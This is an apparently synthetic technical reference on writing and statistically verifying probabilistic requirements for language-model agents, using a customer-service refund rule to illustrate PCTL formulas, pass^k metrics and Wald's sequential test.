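# Writing verifiable requirements for AI systems with probabilistic outputs

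## What makes a requirement verifiable, and what random outputs change

In engineering, a requirement is a written statement of what a system must do or what properties it must have. Buyers and suppliers use requirements to agree in advance on what one side will deliver and the other will accept. The current international standard, ISO/IEC/IEEE's *Systems and software engineering* (2018), defines a requirement as a statement that expresses a need and its constraints and conditions. Most of the practice developed for machines and programs that always give the same response to the same input. An agent built on a language model can give different responses to the same input, so engineers have to write its requirements differently to make them checkable.

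NASA's checklist *How to Write a Good Requirement* uses "shall" for requirements, "will" for facts or declarations of purpose, and "should" for goals. A supplier may miss a "should" and still deliver, but a product that misses a "shall" does not comply unless the customer grants a waiver, NASA's term for a documented release from the requirement.

Verifying a requirement means proving compliance with it by test, analysis, demonstration or inspection. (Validation means checking whether the product serves its intended purpose.) The parties need to agree on the verification procedure early, and NASA's *Requirements Verification Matrix* recommends choosing a way to verify each "shall" while the requirements are still being developed. The outcome is normally pass or fail. SEBoK's *System Verification*, an entry in a reference work for systems engineers, describes the comparison between expected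 and obtained results as "generally binary".

In its influential recommended practice for software requirements, IEEE (1998), the engineers' professional body, defined a requirement as verifiable if a person or machine can check the product against it through a finite, cost-effective process. IEEE rejected "works well" and "shall usually happen" because nobody can define "well" or "usually". It also rejected "the program shall never enter an infinite loop" because, it said, testing for this is theoretically impossible. Its example of a verifiable requirement was that a program shall produce its output within 20 seconds of an event 60% of the time, and within 30 seconds 100% of the time.

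Bertrand Meyer's *The charming naïveté of an IEEE standard* (2011) disputes both verdicts. Exhaustive testing is impossible even for a program that reads an integer and prints it back, so that impossibility cannot be the reason the infinite-loop requirement is unverifiable. No general method decides whether an arbitrary program halts, but an engineer can often prove that a particular one does, so a "never" requirement can sometimes be verified by proof, though not by testing. The 60% example is harder to test than IEEE allowed, because a tester must first define suitable probabilistic hypotheses. Meyer put this in a footnote, but it is the main point for language-model agents. Although the requirement gives a percentage, it does not specify which events count, under what load, or how many of them must be timed.

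### The refund rule

Suppose a company uses a language-model agent for customer service. The agent reads messages, looks up orders, and can call one tool to check a customer's identity and another to pay a refund. Its specification contains the sentence "The agent shall not issue a refund before it has verified the customer's identity."

NASA's checklist advises using positive statements instead of "shall not", but *4D-ARE* (2026), a proposal for specifying language-model agents, argues that older goal-oriented methods assume consistent behaviour and treat obstacles as exceptions, whereas these agents need "must not do" statements as primary constraints. The refund rule is a prohibition because the company wants to prevent a particular event, and rewording the rule would not change that. A more serious defect is that the rule does not define "verified". It is unclear, for example, whether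 the agent has verified a customer who types a date of birth into the chat if it simply replies "thank you, that matches". The company has to decide what counts as verification, for instance only a successful result from the identity tool.

A tester plays a customer, asks for a refund, and watches the agent check their identity and pay it. With an ordinary program, a pass at least shows that the same input will give the same result tomorrow. A pass shows much less about the agent, because an agent that skips the check in one conversation out of ten still passes this test nine times in ten. At a thousand refund requests a day, that agent would pay about a hundred refunds without checking identity. A failed test is more informative, since a single unverified refund violates the rule as written.

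### Where the variation comes from

Part of the variation comes from the model. A language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns a probability to every possible next token, the software draws one, and the process repeats with the longer text. *Towards an Agentic LLM-based Approach to Requirement Formalization from Unstructured Specifications* (2026) describes such a model as autoregressive and probabilistic. One early draw can change the rest of a conversation. An operator can set the software to always take the most likely token, which removes most of this randomness, though small numerical differences on a server can still change the result when two tokens are almost equally likely.

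Removing the randomness of token sampling would not make the agent reliable, because customers' messages vary. Some write three words, some paste in an old email thread, and some claim they proved their identity yesterday. An agent that always gives the same response to the same message may still fail on 2% of these messages, always the same ones, and the company will see that as a failure rate. Repeating one test message a thousand times therefore measures only the effect of token sampling on that message.

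The system's surroundings also change. The identity service may time out, or the vendor may release a new version of the model under the same name. Customers in January, with their Christmas returns, differ from those in June. *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the National Academies, the US scientific advisory body, uses the term distribution shift for a mismatch between training data and the data met after deployment. Its example is a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital and then installed at a hospital with a very different mix of patients. The report also finds that the validity of machine-learning components depends on assumptions, particularly about novel situations, that engineers cannot check before deployment.

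Finally, the failure rate among ordinary customers does not limit the rate among people who deliberately look for failures. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) gives the example of a reference monitor, the component that rules on every request for access. If it correctly denies unauthorized access 99% of the time, attackers can exploit the remaining 1%. If an agent fails at random in 1% of conversations, someone who opens a hundred conversations will get at least one unverified refund with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Someone who finds out which wording works does not need to rely on chance.

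### Runs, conditions and checkers

A run is one complete execution of the system on one task, recorded as a sequence of steps. For the refund agent, a run is one conversation about one refund request, with every message, tool call and tool result in order. Formal papers call this record a trace. *ProbGuard* (2025), a design for monitoring agents while they work, treats the agent and its environment as a stochastic transition system, so a run alternates between states and actions.

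The simplest model of this kind is a Markov chain, a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, where the next state depends only on the present one. A toy chain for the refund agent might start in the state "refund requested" and move to "identity checked" with probability 0.97, to "conversation closed" with probability 0.02, and straight to "refund paid" with probability 0.01. The last move skips the identity check, so the failure probability is 0.01. A real agent's next action depends on the whole conversation so far, so whoever builds the chain must either include that history in the states or accept an approximation.

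A condition is the yes-or-no property that a single run must satisfy. In the refund example, every refund must follow a successful identity check on the same account earlier in the same run. (ISO/IEC/IEEE instead use "condition" to mean the circumstance under which a requirement applies.) A checker is the procedure that decides whether a run satisfies the condition. A short program that reads the tool log can check the refund condition. Checking "The agent shall be courteous" would need a classifier, another model acting as judge, or a person, all of which make mistakes.

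The refund condition is a safety property, which requires that something never happens. A run violates it at an identifiable moment, when the agent issues a refund without an earlier check, and nothing the agent does afterwards can undo the violation. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, gives a similar example in which an agent's plan may look fluent but ignore the rule that authentication must precede data access. A liveness property instead requires that something good eventually happens, such as every customer with a valid claim eventually getting the money. No moment in an open-ended run can show that this requirement has failed, because the refund might still come. If the requirement includes a deadline, such as "within five working days", it can fail on a definite day.

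The distinction matters in practice because an agent that never pays anyone satisfies the refund rule. For this reason, Dantas and colleagues measure success by the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without violating the safety property. A specification for the refund agent would likewise also need to require it to pay valid claims.

### Failure probability and confidence

Replacing "shall not" with "no more than once in a hundred" has a long precedent in safety-critical engineering, though it can look like a retreat. John Rushby, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI, explains that engineers cannot eliminate hazards with certainty because the environment is uncertain, so they state top-level claims quantitatively, such as no catastrophic failure in the lifetime of all airplanes of one type.

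Testing a requirement that contains a probability involves a second number, the confidence level, and people often confuse the two. Suppose the company allows a failure probability of at most 0.01, and the tester accepts the agent if it completes 100 runs, on independently drawn requests, without a failure. An agent whose true failure probability is slightly above 0.01 does not comply, but it still has a chance of about 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%, of being accepted. With 300 runs, the chance drops to about 5%. The extra runs make the test more reliable but don't change how often the agent fails. A confidence level of 95% means that the test accepts a non-compliant agent at most about one time in twenty, not that this particular agent has a 95% chance of complying.

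For a fixed number of runs, higher confidence means a weaker claim about the failure rate. The same 300 clean runs support the claim "failure probability below 1%" at 95% confidence, but only "below about 1.5%" at 99%. The test can also wrongly reject an agent that meets the requirement. An agent with a failure probability of 0.5%, half the permitted rate, has about a 78% chance of failing at least once in 300 runs, and this test would then reject it. A fair procedure has to limit both wrongful acceptance and wrongful rejection, and how well it can do so depends largely on how many runs the parties will pay for.

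### What a complete requirement contains

The refund rule needs eight entries before two parties could run a test and be bound by the result. The values below are illustrative.

| Item | Entry for the refund rule |
|---|---|
| Condition | Every refund follows a successful identity check on the same account, earlier in the run |
| Unit of trial (step, task or session) | One task: a single refund request, from first message to resolution |
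| Input distribution | Refund requests drawn at random from the past quarter's conversations |
| Attacker model | None; a separate requirement covers people who try to talk the agent past the check |
| Threshold | Failure probability of at most 0.01 |
| Confidence | 95% |
| Checker | A program that reads the log of tool calls |
| Version and configuration | Named model version, instructions, tools and sampling settings |

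The full rule might read, "Version 4.2 of the agent shall issue a refund without first checking identity on at most 1% of refund requests drawn at random from last quarter's conversations. The supplier shall demonstrate this at 95% confidence using the tool log."

Parties can easily leave out the unit of trial, which greatly affects the failure rate. If each step fails independently with probability 0.001, a twenty-step task fails about 2% of the time, and a session in which one customer makes several requests fails more often still. The input distribution can also change the rate substantially. If one conversation in twenty concerns a refund, an agent that mishandles 10% of refund requests fails in only 0.5% of all conversations, so a supplier who counts all conversations can report that it meets the 1% threshold.

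Published examples often omit some items on the list. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) shows how to turn a system-level requirement into measurable requirements for a learned component. One example requires the component to detect people inside a given zone with at least 0.93 accuracy. The example gives a threshold but no confidence level or unit of trial, and 0.93 per camera frame is a very different requirement from 0.93 per pedestrian. The guidance also requires separate documents that describe the operating environment and the system, so a project following it would record some of the missing items elsewhere.

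The attacker model needs an entry, even if it is "none", because a blank lets the buyer assume protection that the supplier never tested. The version matters because a verdict applies only to the system that produced the runs, and that system changes if the vendor updates the model or somebody edits the agent's instructions.

### Five views of how to verify it

Engineers and researchers hold five broad views on how a supplier should show compliance. Some use statistical model checking, which samples runs of the system and applies a hypothesis test with bounded error. Others would build a probabilistic model of the agent, such as a Markov chain, and compute the failure probability from it. A third group keeps the "shall not" absolute and uses a monitor to block the offending action at run time, although *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) points out that the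 monitor may have to rely on uncertain facts, such as whether a document contains personal data. A fourth approach, supported in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), uses probabilistic contracts, which divide the system into parts and state what each part may assume about its inputs and what it guarantees in return, with a probability attached. Sceptics argue that no feasible amount of testing can verify very low failure rates. Daniels and Tudor report that industry standards also disagree on statistical evidence for software, with IEC 61508-3 (functional safety) accepting such techniques and DO-178C (airborne software) rejecting them.

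A requirement must be in a form that a machine can evaluate before anyone can compute the probability that a system meets it or program a monitor to check it. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) calls it unrealistic and highly error-prone to expect developers to write that form directly, so translating requirements from English is a separate problem.

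## Translating a "shall" statement into a probabilistic property

Computer scientists can write requirements of this kind in probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), a formal language for statements about systems that move at random from one state to another. Its inventors introduced it in 1994 with the example that, after a request, a service follows within two seconds with a probability of at least 98%. This looks much like IEEE's 20-second requirement, but every part of it has an exact meaning in PCTL.

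### How PCTL works

A PCTL formula describes a Markov chain whose states have labels such as `request` or `served`. PCTL's grammar has two layers, one for statements about a state and one for statements about a run.

```
state formula φ:   true | label | not φ | φ and φ | P≥p [ψ]
run formula ψ:     X φ | φ U φ | φ U≤t φ
```

`X φ` ("next") is true of a run if φ holds after one step. `φ1 U φ2` ("until") is true if φ2 holds at some step and φ1 holds at every step before then. `U≤t` adds that φ2 must hold within t steps. Two common abbreviations are `F φ` ("eventually"), which means that φ holds at some step, and `G φ` ("always"), which means that φ holds at every step.

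The operator P connects the two layers. `P≥0.98 [ψ]` is true of a state if the runs that start there and satisfy ψ have a total probability of at least 0.98. Upper bounds such as `P≤0.01` work the same way. The service example then becomes

```
P≥1 [G (request → P≥0.98 [F≤2 served])]
```

The innermost part, `F≤2 served`, is a condition on a single run. The P around it turns that condition into a statement about a state, and the outer part requires the statement to hold whenever a run reaches a state with a request. PCTL measures time in steps, so the 2 means two seconds only if each step of the chain lasts one second.

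Although the formula contains a probability, it is either true or false of a given chain, and its inventors supplied algorithms to decide which. The position of the inner P also matters. Suppose the service answers 99.9% of daytime requests in time but only 90% of those made at night. If few requests come at night, the service answers well over 98% of all requests in time, but the formula is still false because it requires 98% from every state in which a request is made.

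### The refund rule as a formula

To translate the refund rule, the company first needs labels that a program can read from the tool log. The label `verified` is true at the step where the identity tool returns a success, and `refund` is true at the step where the payment tool makes a payment. Each step contains one tool call or one message, so the two labels are never true at the same step.

"No refund until verified" translates to `not refund W verified`, where W ("weak until") means that no refund may come before verification, even if verification never happens. The more obvious translation, `not refund U verified`, also requires verification to happen, so if a customer abandons the identity check and closes the chat, it counts as a failure by the agent even though the agent issued no refund. In the previous section's toy chain, 97% of runs reach the identity check, 2% close without one,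 and 1% go straight to a refund. The U version therefore holds with probability 0.97 and the W version with probability 0.99, so using U triples the apparent failure rate from 1% to 3%.

The grammar above has no W, but it can describe the failure directly. A run breaks the rule exactly when it stays unverified until a refund, which is `not verified U refund`. With the threshold added, the requirement is

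```
P≤0.01 [not verified U refund]
```

The toy chain meets this with nothing to spare.

A time limit is easy to add, but its effect depends on whether the rule is a prohibition or an obligation. `P≤0.01 [not verified U≤50 refund]` covers only the first fifty steps of a conversation, so an unverified refund at step 51 doesn't count. A tester who cuts conversations off at fifty steps is really testing this weaker rule and should write it down as such. For an obligation, the limit makes the requirement stronger, since without a deadline no finite log can show a failure. The obligation to pay valid claims, which the company needs alongside the prohibition, has the same shape as the service example:

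```
P≥1 [G (valid_claim_verified → P≥0.95 [F≤30 refund])]
```

As written, the prohibition would still permit a refund to one customer's account after a successful check on another's. Preventing this takes a separate pair of labels for each account and a requirement that no account's refund comes before its own check.

The rule is also about the order of events, which the final state of a database usually doesn't record. In *τ-bench*, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) score a conversation by comparing the final database with the expected one. They acknowledge that an agent can pass after issuing a return without the customer's explicit confirmation, which their policy forbids. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) built a larger test of 507 business tasks, including refunds, and removed any task whose checks depended on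 the sequence of tool calls. This was reasonable because there are often several correct ways to do a job. But if the customer turns out to be entitled to the money, neither test would normally catch a refund paid before the identity check, so a company with an ordering rule has to write its own checker.

The formula specifies the condition and the threshold, and leaves most other entries in the refund rule's table to ordinary prose. The chain includes the input distribution if its first step draws the customer's opening message. The formula doesn't include confidence, which describes the test rather than the agent.

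### What engineers write now

Engineers who specify learned components often put numbers in their requirements, but seldom in a form that corresponds to only one formula. In *Exploring Requirement Specification for Software that Learns*, Mavridou, Farrell and colleagues (2024) collected examples from published studies and from a NASA project on steering aircraft along runways. They also manually analysed 770 requirements from missions and industrial case studies that use AI components, and reduced them to 14 general patterns. They report that most of the requirements they collected use probabilities, usually in terms of accuracy, average or confidence, but they give no count.

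The three notions are not interchangeable. One of the patterns requires software to achieve an average value of some parameter. If nine replies take 2 seconds each and a tenth takes 32, the average is 5 seconds, so a limit on the average can hide the slow reply that a customer would complain about. The average equals a success rate only when the parameter is a pass-or-fail score. Accuracy is a success rate, but one of the examples, a robot that shall identify rocks with 80% accuracy, does not specify which rocks, or whether each rock or each photograph counts as a trial.

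"Confidence" causes the most trouble because it is used in two senses. In one of the NASA patterns, software must estimate a parameter to within a margin "with a Y% confidence", which is close to the statistical sense. Elsewhere, Mavridou and colleagues use "confidence level" for how often a requirement must hold. They give two rules for a taxiing aircraft that finds its position with a camera and a neural network. The aircraft must stay within a set distance of the runway's centreline 95% of the time, and it must never leave the runway. They record the percentages in separate attributes, not in the text of the requirements. In this reference's terms, both percentages are thresholds, and neither rule has a confidence level.

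The runway rule translates directly into `P≥1 [G not off_runway]`. The centreline rule is ambiguous, because "95% of the time" could mean 95% of taxiing runs or 95% of the minutes in each run. An aircraft that spends 30 seconds of every ten-minute taxi outside the limit satisfies the second meaning but violates the first, since it leaves the limit on every run. `P≥0.95 [G within_limit]` expresses the first meaning. The grammar above has no operator for a share of time, so an engineer who means minutes needs a different logic or a different measurement.

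Setting a tolerant limit inside an absolute one is sensible, and the refund company could do the same by allowing 1% of refunds below $50 to skip the check and none above that amount. An absolute rule is justified only if something can enforce it.

NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) does this kind of translation. An engineer writes a requirement in restricted English, and FRET generates a formula in temporal logic. The restricted English originally could not express probabilities. In 2024, Mavridou and colleagues described a then-unfinished extension in which a requirement has six fields: condition, component, the word "shall", probability, timing and response. Their example is "The aircraft shall with probability < 0.001 eventually satisfy turn > prescribedDegree", which in PCTL is `P<0.001 [F turn > prescribedDegree]`. It is easy to miss on first reading that this is a prohibition,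 meaning that the aircraft should almost never turn too far. The refund rule might become "When a refund is requested the agent shall with probability ≥ 0.99 until verified satisfy not refund", and whoever writes it would have to make sure that "until" means W and not U.

*Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) describes an extension of FRET that automatically translates probabilistic requirements written in restricted English into probabilistic temporal logic. It includes a proof that the formulas have the intended meaning. Because the proof starts from the restricted English, it doesn't guarantee that the engineer picked the right sentence, and translating from free English introduces errors of its own.

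Even with its new field, FRET leaves out much of what a tester needs. In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) extended the FRET template for a car's lane-keeping system. They added the operating context, a measured quantity, the number of inputs over which to judge it, a failure probability and a confidence entry. They define confidence partly as how often the condition must hold and leave the details to later work, so the earlier ambiguity remains.

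The lane-keeping case also shows how a requirement changes as it is translated for each level of a system. For the car, the probability of leaving the safe area must be less than 10⁻⁸ per hour. For the perception system, this becomes a requirement that position errors not exceed 0.66 metres for more than 143 consecutive camera frames, with a failure probability of 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour. For the neural network, it becomes a classification accuracy of at least 0.889 per frame. If frames failed independently, an 11% error rate could meet the hourly limit, because 143 failures in a row would practically never happen. But neighbouring frames look alike and fail together, and the team's calculation for such persistent errors called for an accuracy of 0.973. They settled on 0.889 after taking other safeguards and test results into account, but did not show how much each contributed, so it is hard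 to defend the figure as derived from the requirement for the car.

### Earlier ways of softening "shall"

Requirements engineers were loosening "shall" before learned components made it necessary. RELAX, a requirements language published in 2009 for systems that reconfigure themselves, lets an engineer mark which requirements must always hold and which may be relaxed under bad conditions. The relaxed requirements use phrases such as "as early as possible", "as many as possible" or "as close as possible to". RELAX defines these phrases using fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be true to a degree between 0 and 1. For example, a reply after three seconds might satisfy "as early as possible" to degree 0.9, and a reply after a minute to degree 0.2.

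A degree of truth of 0.99 means that a single run came very close to satisfying the requirement, while a probability of 0.99 means that one in a hundred runs failed outright. Degrees make sense for the speed or tone of a reply, but not for the refund rule, because the agent either checked the customer's identity before it paid or did not.

Work on partial goal satisfaction from 2004 is a closer precedent. It gives each goal a measurable quantity and a target distribution for that quantity. The standard illustration is an ambulance service that must reach 95% of emergencies within 14 minutes. Equations then relate the target to what each part of the system must achieve, such as how fast a dispatcher must assign a vehicle. This is essentially a probabilistic requirement, with a threshold and a countable unit. It doesn't specify whether the 5% of failures may all occur on the same street. That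 kind of clustering is hardly a concern for ambulances, but it matters a great deal for software that can receive the identical request a thousand times.

### Three readings of "fails at most 1% of the time"

Two refund agents can both have a 1% failure rate over a large sample of customers but fail in different ways. The uniform agent fails at random on 1% of attempts, whatever the customer writes. The blind-spot agent always fails on a particular 1% of messages and never on the rest.

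Whether they both meet the requirement depends on which of at least three readings is intended. The limit may apply to the average over all inputs and random samples, to each input separately, or to all but a stated share of inputs. If the first step of the chain draws the customer's message, PCTL can express all three readings with the same inner condition.

| Reading | Formula, evaluated before the message arrives | Uniform agent | Blind-spot agent |
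|---|---|---|---|
| Average failure rate at most 1% | `P≤0.01 [not verified U refund]` | Meets it | Meets it |
| At most 1% on every input | `P≥1 [X P≤0.01 [not verified U refund]]` | Meets it | Breaks it |
| At most 2% of inputs exceed 1% | `P≥0.98 [X P≤0.01 [not verified U refund]]` | Meets it | Meets it |

The result in the last row depends on the numbers chosen. If only 0.5% of inputs may exceed the limit, the blind-spot agent fails. If instead the limit on each input drops to 0.5% and 2% of inputs may exceed it, the blind-spot agent passes and the uniform agent fails, because it exceeds the limit on every input.

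A tester has to repeat messages to tell the two agents apart. If the uniform agent receives the same message in 100 independent runs, it has about a 63% chance of failing at least once. If the blind-spot agent receives one randomly chosen message 100 times, it has a 99% chance of never failing and a 1% chance of failing every time. With 100 different messages drawn at random, both agents have about a 63% chance of failing at least once.

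If a checker catches a failure before any money moves, retrying helps the uniform agent, which fails twice in a row only once in ten thousand attempts, but not the blind-spot agent. The blind-spot agent's failures may also fall on one group of people, such as customers who write in Portuguese, and anyone who discovers a message in the blind spot can reuse it. But engineers can reproduce these failures, which usually makes them much easier to fix.

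Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that probabilistic guarantees alone cannot deal with a failure that particular inputs trigger every time. They say developers must remove such a failure, and must go through the safety process again if validation finds any reproducible failure. By that standard, the blind-spot agent is unacceptable even if it meets its 1% limit. The rule is reasonable for a lane detector on a highway but probably unworkable for an agent that accepts any text, since a determined tester will nearly always find another message that reliably makes it fail.

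A limit on the average failure rate still allows some inputs to fail often. If the average is at most 1%, then at most 10% of inputs can have a failure rate of 10% or more, and at most 2% can fail half the time or more, since otherwise those inputs alone would push the average over the limit. The share-of-inputs reading doesn't guarantee the average. If 2% of inputs may exceed the 1% limit, those inputs could fail every time, and with a 1% failure rate on all the others, the average would be 2.98%.

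Only the limit on every input implies the limit on the average, and it does so for any mix of those inputs, which makes it attractive to a company that can't predict what its customers will write. It also requires by far the most testing. As calculated in the previous section, supporting a 1% limit at 95% confidence takes about 300 runs without a failure. Testing each of 10,000 stored messages this way would take three million conversations, and the result would cover only those messages.

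For the refund rule, a limit on the average failure rate is a reasonable main requirement, because the company's losses add up the same way whichever customers cause them. But the rule should also have a limit on failure rates for individual messages that is practical to test, for example that no more than 2% of messages lead to failure more than a tenth of the time.

### Measuring repeated success

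Most published scores for agents are averages. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) defines the usual one, pass@1, as the success rate pooled over all tasks and runs, which corresponds to the averaged reading. For customer service, Yao and colleagues proposed pass^k (pronounced "pass hat k"), the probability that an agent succeeds on all of k independent attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. Pass@k, by contrast, is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Pass@k suits programming, where a programmer can test several solutions and keep one that works, but it doesn't suit customer service, where a single failed attempt can send a customer's refund to the wrong person.

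*Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that for a single task with success probability p, pass^k equals p^k. Averaging pass^k over tasks makes it informative about how failures are distributed. The uniform agent has a pass^1 of 99% and a pass^100 of about 37%, while the blind-spot agent scores 99% on both. In general, a steep drop as k grows suggests that failures are scattered at random, and a score that hardly changes suggests that they are concentrated in particular tasks.

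Real agents lie in between. Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, completed about 61% of retail tasks on one attempt and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had been equally hard, pass^8 would have been 0.61⁸, or about 2%. So the model completed some tasks reliably and others only sometimes or almost never.

More recent models can differ modestly in average success but much more in consistency. Li and colleagues gave each model twenty attempts at each of their 507 tasks, so pass^20 is the share of tasks on which a model never failed. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 succeeded on 66.50% of attempts and Moonshot AI's Kimi-K3 on 57.37%, a gap of about nine percentage points. Their pass^20 scores were 47.53% and 17.60%, a gap of about thirty points. Both models would meet a requirement of at least 55% average success, but only Claude Opus 5 would meet a requirement of no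 failures in twenty attempts on at least 40% of tasks.

The estimate of pass^k is easy to misread. If an agent succeeds on c of n attempts at a task, the estimate is the fraction of all possible groups of k attempts that contain no failure. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of 8 successes in 10 attempts, for which the pass^8 estimate is 1/45, or 2.2%, and interprets this as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. But if the true success rate is 80%, that chance is 0.8⁸, or about 17%. The estimate varies widely from one set of 10 attempts to the next. An agent with an 80% success rate will sometimes succeed 9 times, for an estimate of 20%, and sometimes 10 times, for an estimate of 100%. Over many sets, the estimates average 17%. The estimate is therefore nearly useless for a single task and informative only when averaged over many tasks.

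The number of attempts also limits how low a failure probability the measure can verify. A task with a 1% failure probability still passes all twenty attempts 82% of the time, so twenty attempts cannot establish that a task meets a 1% limit. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) warns that when every attempt at a task has the same outcome, the usual formula gives a standard error of zero, although the true probability may not be exactly zero or one.

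All of this assumes that people agree on what counts as the same input. In τ-bench, a repeated task gives the simulated customer the same instructions, but the wording of the conversation changes between attempts. With token sampling switched off, an agent's response to any exact message is practically deterministic, so every failure on an exact message is a blind spot. The same agent can look erratic if the input is defined as "a customer who wants a refund for a kettle", because it succeeds with some phrasings and fails with others.

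*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tests models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs in a photograph that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants, and a model gets credit for a family only if it answers every variant correctly on all four attempts (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. On the stricter measure, family pass^4, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

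That drop is smaller than independent errors would produce. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% on a single try. If its errors had been independent, it would have answered all sixteen correctly in about 70% of families, but it did so in 92.4%. Most of its errors therefore cluster in a few families, as they would for an agent with blind spots. The exam can't be used to estimate a failure rate for ordinary use, because its designers kept only starting questions that at least one model in their trial panel had got wrong. But a family of questions is a better model for the refund agent's inputs than a single exact message, because customers don't send the same text twice. A limit of 1% "on every input" means more if an input is a request together with the different ways people might phrase it.

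## The case for measuring failure rates by sampling

A requirement such as `P≤0.01 [not verified U refund]` limits how often something happens. The most direct way to check it is to run the agent many times and count. Advocates of sampling argue that nothing more is needed. A tester who can draw requests from the stated input distribution, run the agent on them and check the logs can test a limit on the failure probability without knowing how the agent works, so the vendor doesn't have to disclose the model and nobody has to build a Markov chain of it. The calculation uses only the list of passes and failures, so it is the same for an airport queue as for a language model.

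Legay and Delahaye (2010), in *Statistical Model Checking*, describe the advantages of estimating a probability by sampling over computing it from a model of the system. Sampling only requires a system that runs, so it works on systems with infinitely many states, and several machines can share the work. The number of runs needed doesn't depend on the size of the system. The case for sampling is stronger for language models because the alternatives work poorly. According to *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024), deterministic certification methods need access to a model's internals and don't scale to models of this size, and checking every input is futile because a few will always produce a biased answer.

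Sampling requires every run to end in a verdict, so the condition being tested needs a limit on steps or time. It also requires every choice that affects a run to have a probability. An attacker's choice of what to type next does not have one, and Legay and Delahaye warn that sampling cannot handle such choices.

### Two hypotheses with a gap between them

Younes and Simmons (2002), in *Probabilistic Verification of Discrete Event Systems Using Acceptance Sampling*, introduced the form of statistical model checking that most later work builds on. They had in mind simulated systems such as queues, and wrote their properties in a continuous-time relative of PCTL. Their procedure decides whether the success probability p is above or below a threshold θ without estimating p. This saves work because, as Younes, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2006) point out in *Numerical vs. Statistical Probabilistic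 Model Checking*, a precise estimate is wasted effort if it turns out to be far from the threshold.

No test can decide between "p is at least θ" and "p is below θ" while keeping the chance of wrongly rejecting either hypothesis to 5%. If θ is 0.99, an agent with a success probability of exactly 0.99 would have to pass at least 95% of the time, and an agent with 0.98999 at most 5% of the time, although telling them apart would usually take more runs than is feasible. The chance of passing changes smoothly with p, so it cannot drop from 95% to 5% at a single point.

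Younes and Simmons therefore put a gap, which they call an indifference region, around the threshold. Hypothesis H0 becomes "p is at least θ + δ" and H1 becomes "p is at most θ − δ". With θ = 0.99 and δ = 0.005, H0 covers agents that succeed at least 99.5% of the time and H1 covers agents that succeed at most 98.5% of the time. The parties agree in advance to accept either verdict if the true success rate lies between these values.

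The test must also satisfy two error limits. The probability of accepting H1 when H0 is true, which means rejecting a good agent, must be at most α. The probability of accepting H0 when H1 is true, which means accepting a bad agent, must be at most β. Younes and Simmons first state the limits this way, but then write them as the probability that H0 is true given that the test accepted H1, and the probability that H1 is true given that it accepted H0. The first version is correct, and Younes and colleagues use only that version in 2006.

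A test that rarely accepts a bad agent can still leave the buyer with many bad agents among those accepted. Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 agents, of which 50 are good and 950 are bad, and the test wrongly rejects 5% of the good agents and wrongly accepts 5% of the bad ones. It accepts about 47 good agents and about 47 bad ones, so half of the accepted agents are bad even though both error rates are within their limits. To work out how likely an accepted agent is to be good, the buyer would also need to know how many of the submitted agents were good, which can't be learned by running one agent more times.

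### Wald's sequential test

To choose between the hypotheses, Younes and Simmons use the sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald published in 1945. After every run, the tester compares how well the two hypotheses explain the results so far. Writing p0 for θ + δ and p1 for θ − δ, the tester calculates

```
         p1^successes × (1 − p1)^failures
ratio =  --------------------------------
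         p0^successes × (1 − p0)^failures
```

A large ratio means that a bad agent would be more likely than a good one to produce these results, and a small ratio means the reverse. The tester accepts H0 when the ratio falls to β/(1 − α) or below, accepts H1 when it rises to (1 − β)/α or above, and otherwise does another run.

Younes and Simmons print these two conditions the wrong way round, so that a large ratio leads to accepting H0. Legay and Delahaye repeat the error in their overview. Younes and colleagues print the correct version, as does *Statistical Model Checking based Analysis of Biological Networks* (2018). An engineer who programmed the 2002 version would reject every agent with a long clean record and accept one that failed its first three runs. Checking a program against another paper takes care, because the labels also vary. In *Statistical Verification of Quantitative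 Hyperproperties* (2026), H0 is the hypothesis that the probability is low and H1 that it is high, so accepting H1 on a large ratio is correct.

With p0 = 0.995, p1 = 0.985 and both errors at 5%, the test accepts the agent when the ratio falls to 0.05/0.95, or about 0.053, and rejects it when the ratio reaches 19. Each success multiplies the ratio by 0.985/0.995, or about 0.99, and each failure multiplies it by 0.015/0.005, which is 3. The test therefore needs 292 successes without a failure to accept the agent, and one failure cancels the effect of about 109 successes.

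| Failures so far | Successes needed for acceptance | The latest failure causes rejection if it comes after |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 292 | – |
| 1 | 401 | never |
| 2 | 510 | never |
| 3 | 618 | 34 successes or fewer |
| 4 | 727 | 143 successes or fewer |
| 5 | 836 | 252 successes or fewer |

The number of runs therefore depends on the agent. An agent that never fails passes after 292 runs. By Wald's approximations, an agent with a success probability of 0.995 takes about 600 runs on average, and one with 0.985 takes between 400 and 500. Agents near the threshold take longest, and one with a success probability of exactly 0.99 needs more than 700 runs on average. The test accepts that agent roughly 40% of the time. A fixed-length test with the same error limits would need about 1,050 runs for every agent and would pass those with up to nine failures.

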